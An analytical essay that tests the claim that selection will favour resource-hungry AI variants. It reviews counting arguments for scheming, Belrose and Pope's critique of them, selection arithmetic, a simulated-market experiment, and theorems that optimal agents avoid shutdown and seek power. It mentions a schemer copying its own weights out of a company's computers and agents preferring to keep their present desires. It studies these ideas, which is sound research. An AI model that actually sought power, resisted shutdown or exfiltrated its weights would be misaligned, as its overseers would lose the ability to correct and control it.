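# Do expansionist AI variants win by selection? Testing the claim against the critique of counting arguments

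## The claim, the counting critique and how selection works

Natural selection is the process by which types that leave more copies come to make up more of a population. Biologists developed the idea for organisms, economists have long applied it to firms, and some writers on AI safety have recently applied it to AI systems. Broadly, they claim that as many AI systems compete, the ones that seek ever more resources will come to dominate the world, whatever their designers wanted. Resources here means money, computing hardware, energy, access to accounts and machines, and anything else an AI system can turn into more copies of itself or more influence over events.

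The claim is about *variants*, which are heritable types of AI system whose copies share a policy (a way of acting in each situation). A variant could be a model family or one configuration of a model. An *expansionist*, or resource-hungry, variant is disposed to acquire and reinvest resources whenever it can. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) defends a closely related claim, that evolutionary forces could make the most influential future AI agents selfish. It argues that natural selection produces selfish behaviour, and that the limited situations in which it produces altruism do not resemble AI development. It also argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the safety measures that would otherwise hold it back.

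Other arguments for expecting dangerous AI are *counting arguments*: there are more possible Xs than Ys, so we will probably get an X. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticized this kind of inference about training, the process that produces an AI model, but did not discuss competition among finished systems. Their objections carry over to the selection claim if it is also a counting argument. Otherwise, supporting the claim requires evidence about which variants multiply faster.

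### Three readings of the claim

The claim that "the most successful AI variants will be resource-hungry" may mean that most of the kinds of AI system that could succeed are resource-hungry. On this reading, the claim is a count of possible types, so it involves no population and no passage of time. Making that count requires a rule for telling one type from another.

The speaker may instead mean that expansionist variants will hold most of the resources after a period of competition. This is a forecast about a population, and it is logically independent of how many types are expansionist. Even if only one type in a million is expansionist, it could end up with nearly everything. Expansionist types could also be the vast majority and still lose to a single modest type that customers prefer and developers therefore copy.

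The sentence can also be read as true by definition. If "successful" just means "holding many resources", then successful variants hold many resources, whatever they are like and however they got them. The mistake is to treat the forecast as equally certain. A writer might observe that the winners of a competition for computing power will have a lot of it, and then call them power-hungry, which is a further claim about their dispositions.

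Holding resources, seeking them and valuing them for their own sake are different things. A translation model that runs on half of a company's servers holds a lot of computing power, but the company's managers allocated it, and the model does nothing to get more. A trading agent that reinvests its profits in more copies of itself does seek resources, but it may seek them only as a means to another goal.

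*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a post on the site of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws this last distinction for motives that might arise in training. An "influence-seeker" chooses actions by how much they help it get selected, and so keep its influence once people deploy the model. A "schemer" wants some consequence of being selected, such as a world with more paperclips, and pursues influence as a means to it. The two may behave alike for a long time, but their behaviour diverges when the schemer finds a better route to its goal, such as copying its own weights out of the company's computers. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, makes the general point that motives that produce near-identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. The definition of an expansionist variant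 covers both motives. That is probably the right choice for forecasting who ends up with the resources, at least until a variant starts using what it has gathered for something else.

Evidence about an AI's effects does not establish what it seeks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) classes a trait as selfish if it expands the influence of AIs at the expense of humans, whether or not they intend it. By this definition, an AI that automates a task and leaves many people jobless has behaved selfishly, even if it has no notion of what a human is. The definition is workable for someone concerned with harm. But if AIs that are selfish in this sense had spread, that would show that widely used AIs displace people and leave open whether any of them seeks resources.

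### Carlsmith's argument and the overfitting parody

The argument that Belrose and Pope attacked comes from *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), a report written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asks whether an advanced AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He has in mind training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts a network's numerical weights in many small steps to improve its performance.

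In his counting argument, a model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward. If the trainers reward it for collecting gold coins during an episode (one bounded stretch of activity), it has to value gold coins in that episode, something very closely correlated with them, or the reward itself. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, such as paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because performing well now helps it gain power later, which it can use to pursue any of these goals. So in a sense there are more schemers than non-schemers that perform well in training. Other things equal, we should therefore expect SGD to select a schemer.

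Carlsmith himself does not put much weight on this strict version. He notes that the space of goals seems infinite, and that "count" is a loose stand-in for a *measure*, a rule that says how much weight each region of the space receives. He also warns that neglecting the power of selection is like arguing that building a car must be very hard because most arrangements of car parts are not a car. To illustrate with an invented figure, suppose that there are 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every goal of another kind. If each step of training can at least halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps are enough to overcome those odds, and a very large training run has many more.

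Belrose and Pope answer the strict version with a parody. Networks that generalise (do well on examples not used in training) must implement fairly specific functions, while networks that *overfit* (do well only on the training examples) can do almost anything on other examples. By this reasoning, there are "more" overfitting networks, so we should expect SGD to produce one. Before the rise of deep learning, many people expected roughly this of networks with more adjustable weights than training examples.

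The critique's worked example is a network that other researchers trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 10,000² = 100,000,000 pairs of inputs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999 to the power 100,000,000 ways to assign a sum to every pair. The training set had 992 problems. Getting them all right fixes 992 answers and leaves the other 99,999,008 free, so about 10 to the power 430,096,561 functions still have perfect training accuracy. The proportion of these that get even half of the remaining problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. Yet networks trained on this problem do generalise, and larger networks usually generalise better than small ones, even though they can express more of the functions that fail on new problems.

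Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can learn the bad functions. Goldstein's group rewarded networks for failing on held-out examples and obtained models with near-perfect training accuracy that did no better than chance on new cases. Many of these models were close, in weight space, to a solution that ordinary SGD found and that scored 98.5% on the test. Ordinary training reliably does not find the bad networks, even though many exist nearby.

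Commenters on the essay, including Evan Hubinger, pointed out a weakness in the parody. It counts functions, but training adjusts parameters, and many more parameter settings implement a simple function than a convoluted one. Someone who counts parameter settings would therefore no longer predict overfitting. This correction is fair, but it concedes a good deal, and another commenter asked what the counting itself still contributes. Counting works for lottery tickets because every ticket has the same chance of winning. When some possibilities are much more likely than others, the argument depends on their probabilities rather than their number.

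### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace the error to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when nothing is known to favour any of them. The rule seems sound for coins and dice because people design dice to land on each face a sixth of the time. If it is applied to a die's exact orientation in space, it predicts that dice will often come to rest on a corner. If the only two possibilities are that an event happens or doesn't, it gives every event a probability of one half.

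The classic illustration is Bertrand's paradox, which *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) brings to the AI debate. It concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. If we join two random points on the circumference, the probability is 1/3. If we pick a random point on a random radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, the probability is 1/2. If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4. Each method spreads probability evenly, but over different things, so the question has no answer until we specify how the chord is chosen.

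A count of AI types has the same defect. If we classify variants by what they ultimately want, paperclip hoarders and staple hoarders are two types, and there are a great many expansionist types. If we classify them by strategy, all the hoarders belong to one type, "acquire and reinvest", while there are many modest types, since a variant might respect many different limits. The systems are the same in both counts. Theorems about optimal policies make some counts of this kind exact, but those counts too must be linked to what an actual process produces.

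Some philosophers want to keep a restricted form of the principle of indifference. Michael Huemer would apply it only to variables that explain the others. On that view, indifference over goals might be legitimate if an AI had a distinct "goal slot" that drove its behaviour and that training could fill with any goal. Belrose and Pope reply that goals are better understood as summaries of patterns in behaviour, and that keeping general machinery for every possible goal is less efficient than specialising. Belrose later described this part of the essay as "an argument in the alternative", which readers who reject indifference outright can skip.

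### Carlsmith's reply and the rejoinder

Carlsmith is moved by the version he calls hazy. He argues that there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still get high reward, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless we have a strong reason to think training would avoid them. He does not claim that every individual model is equally likely.

Responding to the essay, Carlsmith defended this with an analogy. Suppose we know only that Bob ate out in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It seems sensible to assign a high probability to his having eaten Chinese food. We then learn that Bob played golf on another day, though the city has a thousand cinemas and only a hundred golf courses. Counting would have misled us about his leisure, but that hardly seems a reason to be confident that he didn't eat Chinese food. Similarly,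 learning that SGD does not overfit need not lower the probability of scheming much, as long as its other biases remain unknown. People who reason under ignorance will often give weight to possibilities that turn out to be false, and Carlsmith asked his critics what they would do instead. He agreed that real evidence about the biases of training, like evidence that Bob loves Mexican food, could quickly far outweigh the count.

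Belrose and Pope had already rejected the hazy version of the counting argument in their essay. They wrote that it still spreads probability over an ill-defined set of "ways", and that a hazy argument for overfitting is just as easy to construct. Many researchers found the overfitting argument persuasive for years before experiments refuted it. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, while Carlsmith put it at about 25% for a goal-directed, situationally aware model trained by standard methods. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024) adopted the critique from a draft and rated the counting argument at "~0 evidence". Belrose has since defended "no evidence" as a fair shorthand for a negligible amount.

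Carlsmith seems right that ignorance is a poor ground for confidence in either direction, and 0.1% is a confident estimate. But his analogy relies on restaurants already being divided into units that everybody recognises, and goals have no such division, as the chord example showed.

The dispute has limited bearing on the selection claim. A vague argument can justify considering the possibility that some AI variants will be expansionist. It cannot support the forecast that those variants will win, because the forecast depends on a specific bias in the process, namely that expansionist aims make variants multiply faster. Anyone who asserts that bias is no longer reasoning from ignorance and needs evidence for it.

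Refuting the counting argument also has a limited effect: it removes one bad reason for the forecast but doesn't show that the forecast is wrong. In the comments on *Counting arguments in AI safety*, its author gives an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would build an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would give it legs, and most would build blobs of brain tissue. Yet clever animals with legs are common because lineages converged on legs under selection. The author suggests that harmlessness to humans could also be rare among possible AIs but favored by selection. The same could be true of hunger for resources, which may spread if it helps AI variants survive and multiply, even if few possible AIs have it.

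### How selection works

Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, finds the same mistake in creationist writing. A creationist computes the chance that a working protein would assemble itself in one go, gets something like one in 10¹⁵⁰, and concludes that evolution cannot have produced it. But evolution makes small changes to things that already work. The proteins behind red and green colour vision are about 96% similar, so a lineage that has one needs little change to reach the other. Biologists describe this with a *fitness landscape*, a map of variants on which fitter ones stand higher. According to Gyges, the size of the map hardly matters provided that the slopes are smooth enough to climb.

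Selection needs three conditions, which *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The members of a population must differ (variation), copies must resemble their originals (heredity), and some types must leave more copies than others (differential propagation). AI systems can satisfy all three. Developers release many models, and users configure them in many ways. A copied file of weights or a copied prompt largely preserves the original's behaviour. People and programs copy some systems far more than others. Selection doesn't require any variant to want to spread or to know that it is competing.

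*Fitness* is the rate at which a variant's copies or resources multiply in a given environment. Suppose that a variant's numbers multiply by a factor *w* in each generation. After *t* generations they have multiplied by *w* to the power *t*. To get the variant's share of the population, divide its numbers by everybody's:

share of variant 1 after *t* generations = p₁w₁ᵗ ÷ (p₁w₁ᵗ + p₂w₂ᵗ + p₃w₃ᵗ + …)

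Here p₁ is the variant's starting share and w₁ its fitness, and likewise for the others. The denominator is the same for every variant, so a variant's share is proportional to its starting share times its fitness to the power *t*. For any two variants, the ratio of their shares is the starting ratio multiplied by (w₁/w₂)ᵗ.

A variant that starts as one in a million and multiplies 10% faster than the rest reaches half the population in about 145 generations, because its ratio to the rest grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation and 1.1 to the power 145 is roughly a million. Observers would see little for most of that time, since the variant is still only about one in a thousand after 72 generations. Once it has reached half, it takes another 48 generations to reach 99%. An incumbent that starts at 99% and multiplies 5% slower than its rival falls to half in about 90 generations and to 1% in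 about 90 more.

| Starting share | Multiplication relative to rivals | Generations until it holds half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% faster | 72 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10% faster | 145 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 10% faster | 217 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% faster | 1,388 |
| 99 in 100 | 5% slower | 90 (falling) |

Every factor of a thousand in the starting handicap delays this variant by about 72 generations. Carlsmith's example of the 2¹⁰⁰ goals uses the same arithmetic with a larger advantage per step. A hundred halvings bring odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to one down to even, while a 10% advantage would take about 727 generations to do so.

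With fixed fitness, then, starting numbers set the delay and fitness sets the winner. A count of possible types can at most say something about starting shares, and it does even that only if types turn up in proportion to how many of them are possible. (Numbers count for more when chance wipes out a new variant while it is still rare, or when variants tie in fitness.)

People may care about the delay itself. If a generation is a new model family every six months, 145 generations take more than seventy years, but they take only six days if it is a prompt that software agents copy every hour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes a similar allowance in its account of training. It predicts motives from how far the behaviour a motive causes leads to that motive being selected, and from "implicit priors" that cover everything else, including counting arguments. The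 post compares this to Bayesian updating, in which a prior probability and the evidence combine into a posterior, and it bases its predictions on the posterior because training does not fully optimise behaviour. The share rule has the same form, with starting share as the prior and fitness as the evidence. A commenter on the post's Alignment Forum copy objected that counting arguments are invalid even as priors unless they are based on the actual biases of neural networks.

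### One supply of variants, two winners

The rule does not explain where differences in fitness come from. Pilgrim and colleagues built a small market in which they could set the source. Each run had twenty agents, all using the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differing only in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market, and a newcomer replaced it, using a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors, reworded by the language model. No agent learned the payment rule, received feedback or had any memory, so the agents' strategy cannot explain the results.

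In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output (a word or fragment of a word) cost one unit. At the initial average of 309 tokens per problem, an agent in this second market lost about 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. A neutral condition had no payments. Each round, the experimenters removed two agents at random and replaced them with reworded copies of randomly chosen agents.

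| Condition (ten runs each) | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per problem, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The neutral condition bears most directly on counting. Rewording alone seemed to push prompts towards longer and more accurate work. With ten runs the change was not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues do not rule out a bias in the supply of new variants. Terse agents took over in the market that charged for tokens, even though a count of what rewording tends to produce would have favoured wordier ones. In eight of that market's ten runs, the whole final population descended from a single founder. By comparing the markets with the neutral baseline, the experimenters could attribute three of the four market changes to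 selection. The exception was the rise in token use in the market that rewarded accuracy, which rewording alone might have produced.

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nobody penalised it, because agents that write less also calculate less carefully. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. Resource hunger could spread in the same indirect way, by accompanying a trait that customers pay for, and so could restraint. The experiment cannot show which is more likely, because its agents used tokens without seeking to acquire anything, its tasks were sums, and the experimenters wrote the rules. It does show that the same starting population can have opposite winners under two payment schemes, so we can't say which variant is fitter without specifying the environment.

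Real populations can also depart from the simple rule because a variant's fitness depends on what the others are doing. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) models this with replicator dynamics, a version of the share rule in which a strategy's fitness is its expected payoff in the current mix. The strategies are ways people can work: without AI, with AI as a complement to their skills, or with AI as a substitute for them. Both ways of using AI beat using none, but complementers cannot resist *invasion* by substituters, meaning that substitution grows even when it starts out rare among them. However, the strategy that invades is not always the one that serves the population best. After 18 generations in the paper's separate simulations, populations seeded with 10% complementers overtook those seeded with 10% substituters.

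New variants also keep appearing. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), 512 simulated users copy one another's AI assistants according to performance, with some mutation in each generation. No type takes over completely, and the population fluctuates around a favoured region. In such cases, a forecast that a variant "wins" should mean only that it and its near relatives become the most common.

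The calculation changes again when chance events affect all copies at once. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that a single failure can hit every instance of an AI lineage, because the instances share weights and infrastructure. When risk is shared in this way, the relevant measure of fitness is the expected logarithm of the factor by which a type multiplies each generation. A type that grows fast in most generations but loses nearly everything in one can have low fitness by this measure, even if its average growth factor is high.

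### Three questions for each case

We can ask three questions about any argument that expansionist variants will win. Does its author count types, goals, policies, copies or units of resource? What does the author assume about fitness, in which environment and against which rivals? Does the author support that assumption with a proof, a measurement, a simulation whose rules the author chose, or only the count?

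Carlsmith's strict argument counts the goals compatible with high reward. It assumes that SGD is equally likely to reach each of them, and only the principle of indifference supports that assumption. Pilgrim and colleagues count agents and their behaviour after 25 rounds. The rules of their markets set fitness, and a neutral control separates the effects of fitness from those of the rewording, so their evidence is good, but only for arithmetic in those two markets. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* forecasts which agents will be most influential, so the objection that it merely counts types does not apply. It assumes that selfish AIs are fitter than altruistic ones under the competition that AI developers face, and its case is as strong as the evidence for that assumption.

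## Theorems that most goals favour power

Most counting arguments about AI leave the count vague, but two papers prove, for simple model environments, that most of the goals an agent could have give it reason to stay alive and keep its options open. Both build on *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents will tend to pursue things such as survival and resources whatever they ultimately want, because these help with so many different goals. Critics had objected that this idea projects human instincts onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with mathematics in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

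If most goals favour power, then a world with many AIs and many goals should be full of power-seekers. The theorems therefore seem to support the selection claim without anyone having to measure which variants multiply fastest. Whether this argument works depends on what "most" means.

### Power as average attainable value

The setting is a *Markov decision process*, a model of an agent that moves between situations called states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the probability of each possible next state. A *reward function* assigns a number to every state. A policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward, with reward that arrives *t* steps later multiplied by γᵗ. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a patient agent has a γ close to 1.

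Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a given state, they work out the most reward that an agent starting there could expect under one reward function, and then average this over many reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function and V*(s) is the highest total reward an agent can expect from state *s*. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

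For example, suppose an agent can either stop, which leaves it forever in a state called Off, or continue, which lets it choose among three other end states, A, B and C. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 1. An agent that has stopped gets Off's reward, which averages 1/2. An agent that has continued can take the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4, so it has more power.

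Whether continuing is optimal is a separate question from how much POWER it gives. A very patient agent should continue if the highest of the four end-state rewards belongs to A, B or C. Each of the four is equally likely to be the highest, so continuing is optimal for three quarters of reward assignments. This matches the POWER figure by coincidence. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the other to 2/3, yet the less powerful option is optimal two times out of three. The link between optimal behaviour and power is therefore not true by definition.

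The proof that most rewards favour continuing works by swapping. If Off, A, B and C all have different rewards and Off has the largest, stopping is optimal. Swapping Off's reward with that of A, B or C makes continuing optimal. Each assignment of rewards that favours stopping therefore produces three that favour continuing, and no two stopping assignments produce the same one. Of the 24 ways to assign four different rewards, 6 favour stopping and 18 favour continuing.

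Turner and colleagues call the set of all such arrangements an *orbit*. They prove that if relabelling states can turn one set of long-run outcomes into part of a larger set, then at least half of every orbit favours the larger set, ignoring ties. As a result, very patient optimal agents tend not to end up in any given end state, including the one that represents shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while avoiding it leaves thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them do not resemble the game's own score.

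These results cover agents that see the whole state of a finite environment and act optimally in it. An expansionist variant does much more than avoid switching itself off, and Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that keeping options open leads to accumulating resources at other agents' expense. They also write that they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking policies would disempower others.

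### What changes when the measure changes

The figure of three quarters came from one measure over rewards. Other measures give different figures for the same agent and the same four end states. The measures below are invented, and the arithmetic assumes a very patient agent.

| How rewards arise | Share for which continuing is optimal |
|---|---|
| All four independent, between 0 and 1 | 75% |
| As above, but Off's reward ranges from 0 to 2 | 37.5% |
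| As above, but A's reward ranges from 0 to 2 and Off's from 0 to 1 | 87.5% |
| A, B and C always share one reward | 50% |
| Designers make Off the best state nine times in ten, otherwise as in the top row | 7.5% |

When A, B and C always share a reward, having all three options is worth no more to the agent than having one. As with counts of AI types, the result depends on how we divide the outcomes. If we had split Off into three states by the hour the agent stopped, and let the reward vary with the hour, the count would also have been even.

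The theorem still holds because it concerns orbits, in this case the set of four measures that each give a different state the wider range of rewards. Three of them make continuing optimal 87.5% of the time, and the fourth, which gives the wider range to Off, makes it optimal 37.5% of the time. The average is 75% again. Most of these measures therefore favour continuing, whichever one we began with. But predicting an actual agent requires knowing which of the four describes it, and a designer who wants a machine to stop on request will not choose among them at random.

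Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they say that their "most" weights every member of an orbit equally, although people may be more likely to specify some members than others. They also write that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking only if we have no prior information, and that we do have some, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to specify one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may well be right, but it is a claim about the mistakes designers make, which the proof does not cover.

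Patience also matters. An agent with γ near 0 looks only at the reward of the next state. If rewards are independent and identically distributed, it is as likely to stop as to continue, no matter how many end states it could reach by continuing.

### Agents that are not optimal

Real AI systems are rarely optimal, but *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the result depends very little on optimality. The paper treats an agent as a procedure that takes in a setting, such as a utility function, and outputs a choice. The procedure is *retargetable* from outcomes A to outcomes B if rearranging any setting that makes it choose A produces a setting that makes it choose B. If *n* different rearrangements do this without producing the same setting twice, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to B as to A. In the example with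 one end state against three, *n* is 3, so at least 3/(3 + 1), or three quarters, of each orbit favours continuing or is neutral. The 2019 paper guaranteed only half.

The running example is a simplified Pac-Man with three outcomes: death, a cherry and an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. An agent that maximises utility survives in four of the six cases, and so does an agent that minimises it. An agent that usually picks better options but sometimes errs survives with a probability of at least 99.3% in the same four cases as the maximiser. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 certainly survives in two cases and has a 50% chance of surviving in the other four.

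The result is general enough to cover an agent that does its best to frustrate its own goals, which has the same tendency to survive as one that pursues them well. Turner and Tadepalli also include a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1. For all these agents, more settings lead to the larger set of outcomes.

The answer also depends on which things we rearrange. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player starts with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose every other action is fatal. If the agent's rewards depend on its actions, at least four fifths of each orbit favours an action other than climbing down, so the agent dies under most reward settings. It climbs down and survives under most settings if its rewards depend instead on where it ends up. Turner and Tadepalli expect useful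 systems to be retargetable over final outcomes, and consider retargetability over actions alone less worrying and less useful.

Turner and Tadepalli also argue that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no reward for items in other rooms could get it to go to them. Go-Explore, a later algorithm built for exploration, can find those items and pursue whichever ones the reward favours. They speculate that sufficiently advanced training would therefore produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward function. They acknowledge that this requires different rewards to instil different internal goals. Their results do not apply to a "stubborn" procedure that makes the same choice under every setting. They also write that the results are not a cause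 for concern if the AI shares human interests.

The second paper drops the assumption that agents are optimal but still weights the settings within each orbit equally. Anyone forecasting how real systems will behave would have to justify that equal weighting.

Turner later came to think that the theorems had little bearing on how AI systems turn out. In his 2024 memo, he accepted Belrose and Pope's critique of the scheming argument and counted both of his own papers as irrelevant counting arguments. He regrets spending thousands of hours proving such theorems, and blames the common belief that reinforcement learning produces systems that seek to maximise reward. He argues that in modern methods, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network, and nothing guarantees that the finished network will have reward as its goal. If he is right, a theorem about policies that are optimal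 for a reward function describes policies that training may never produce.

The memo disputes the relevance of the proofs but not their correctness. It also targets only the idea that ordinary language-model training followed by light fine-tuning would spontaneously produce a schemer. Turner sets aside systems that people deliberately train as autonomous agents, and he still worries about competitive pressure to automate economic decisions. Competition could lead agents to seek power, or spread power-seeking once it existed, regardless of how many possible goals favour power.

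### Useful to have and rational to pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants, for the sake of argument, that an AI's goals are random, but distinguishes two claims that discussions of AI often conflate: that power would be useful to an agent that had it, and that the agent would be rational to pursue it. A billion dollars would help Gallow with his projects, but he is not trying to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take time he values more and would probably fail. He rejects the reply that these drawbacks are smaller for a superintelligence. A drawback is something the agent does not want, so the reply assumes something about desires that are supposed to be unknown.

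Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires assign a number to every way the world could be. He draws these numbers at random, independently of one another, from distributions that are symmetric around a common average. He proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of two acts. This is consistent with the theorems, because the figure of three quarters came from the agent's ability to choose among A, B and C after continuing. If continuing instead led to A, B or C by chance, each with probability 1/3, Sia would compare Off with the average of the three, and by symmetry would prefer continuing half the time.

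Gallow does find such an effect in decisions with several stages. If Sia can commit to a plan, three of her four plans begin with continuing. If she can't, she still compares Off with the best of the other three. Either way, random desires bias her towards choices that leave her more choices later. He also finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, and another towards keeping her present desires. As an example of the last, suppose that changing her desires would lead to one known result, while keeping them would let her pick the better of two. If the values of the three results are independent and identically distributed, she keeps her desires two-thirds of the time.

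None of these is a bias towards survival or resources as such. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she chooses again. Playing leads to many further choices and the safe option leads to none, so a Sia with random desires who commits to plans is much more likely to play. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are unlikely to say either.

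His examples separate things that usually go together, and in most real settings an agent that is destroyed has no later choices. But it is hard to avoid the conclusion that we have to examine the particular decision. Sia's situation includes the downsides of seeking power, the chance of failure and what she could have had without seeking it, and the count of end states leaves out all three.

### Random goals and aversion to power

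Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to preserve what is right in the convergence thesis without relying on the special setting of reinforcement learning. He represents a position by the set of *lotteries* it makes available, where a lottery gives each final outcome a probability. An agent gains power when this set grows. He treats the agent's utility function as random and assumes only that swapping utilities between outcomes leaves its probability unchanged, that no range of utility functions is ruled out, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something.

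If one position offers every lottery that another offers, and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. All-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power might come close to expanding an agent's options in this way, although Tarsney calls the connection an idealisation. Agents would also accept some risk to reach such a position. But real options almost always involve trade-offs, so one set rarely contains the other.

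Tarsney proves that no notion of power can rank all positions and still predict what random agents will choose. A four-outcome version of his example shows why. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 expects a utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 expects 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Which position more agents choose therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is, and symmetry between outcomes doesn't determine that because it is compatible with both kinds.

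Agents may also like or dislike seeking power for its own sake. Some people dislike wielding power even when it would serve their ends, and an AI could too. Tarsney leaves a full treatment to later work but suggests that, if we don't know an agent's basic preferences, it is as likely to be intrinsically averse to power as attracted to it. The two possibilities would then cancel on balance, leaving a weaker tendency in favour of power.

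The arithmetic supports his claim as long as the assumption holds. In the earlier example of an agent that can stop or continue, suppose a fifth of agents refuse to continue whatever the rewards, a fifth insist on continuing, and the other three fifths follow the rewards. Agents then continue in 20% + 0.6 × 75% = 65% of cases, down from 75% but still a majority. If instead three fifths refuse, none insist, and the rest follow the rewards, the share is 0.4 × 75% = 30%.

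This argument again relies on the principle of indifference, now applied to attitudes towards power rather than to outcomes. Tarsney offers it as a description of total ignorance, which is reasonable, but it could be wrong about actual AI systems in either direction. Developers who penalise systems for seizing access they were not given would make aversion to power more common, if the lesson generalises, while those who reward profit or victory might make attraction to it more common. Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of actual AI agents will be random or close to random.

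### From most goals to most AIs

The theorems concern one agent whose goal we do not know. For a population, the argument would be that many AIs will exist with many different goals and will act competently on them, and that because most goals make power-seeking worthwhile, most of these AIs will seek power.

The weak point is the move from most goals to most AIs. The share of power-seekers in a population is

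m₁s₁ + m₂s₂ + m₃s₃ + …

where m₁ is the share of AIs that have goal 1, and s₁ is 1 if that goal makes power-seeking the best course in their situation and 0 if it does not. The theorems concern the *s* terms. They imply that within each orbit at least half, or three quarters, or some larger part, are not 0 (leaving ties aside). The *m* terms depend on which goals developers train for, what training actually instils, and how many copies people run. If 90% of AIs have goals that make stopping best when the task is done, and the rest have random goals, then the share that continues in the four-state example is 7.5%, exactly as it was for a single agent under the same measure.

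A larger population does not help. If each AI's goal were drawn independently from a symmetric measure, the share of AIs that continue would get closer to three quarters as their number grew, but copies of one model share the same goal. If that goal were drawn at random, a million copies would have a 75% chance of all continuing and a 25% chance of all stopping. Whatever process gives the AIs different goals also determines the measure.

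The convergence argument may be weaker for another reason when many agents compete for power. Tarsney finds that the argument is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. He thinks it may be of relatively little use for predicting how agents will behave in a world of many powers, where none can hope for that much power and trying to get it is risky and closes off other good options. Competition among many AI systems looks more like this second case, at least until one pulls far ahead.

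An argument from growth doesn't depend on the measure being right, because the starting share of power-seekers only affects how long they take to spread. If they multiply 10% faster per generation than everyone else, they grow from 75% to 99% of the population in about 37 generations, and from 7.5% to 99% in about 75.

Differences in growth rate can just as easily reverse the count. Under the symmetric measure, three quarters of AIs have goals that favour continuing. But if developers copy the systems that stop when told to and retire many of those that don't, the systems that stop might multiply 10% faster. They would then make up half the population after about 12 generations, and their share would keep rising. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because continuing can serve most goals better in the four-state problem without leaving more copies. An agent could likewise gain a great deal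 of power and use all of it to make paperclips, leaving none for further growth.

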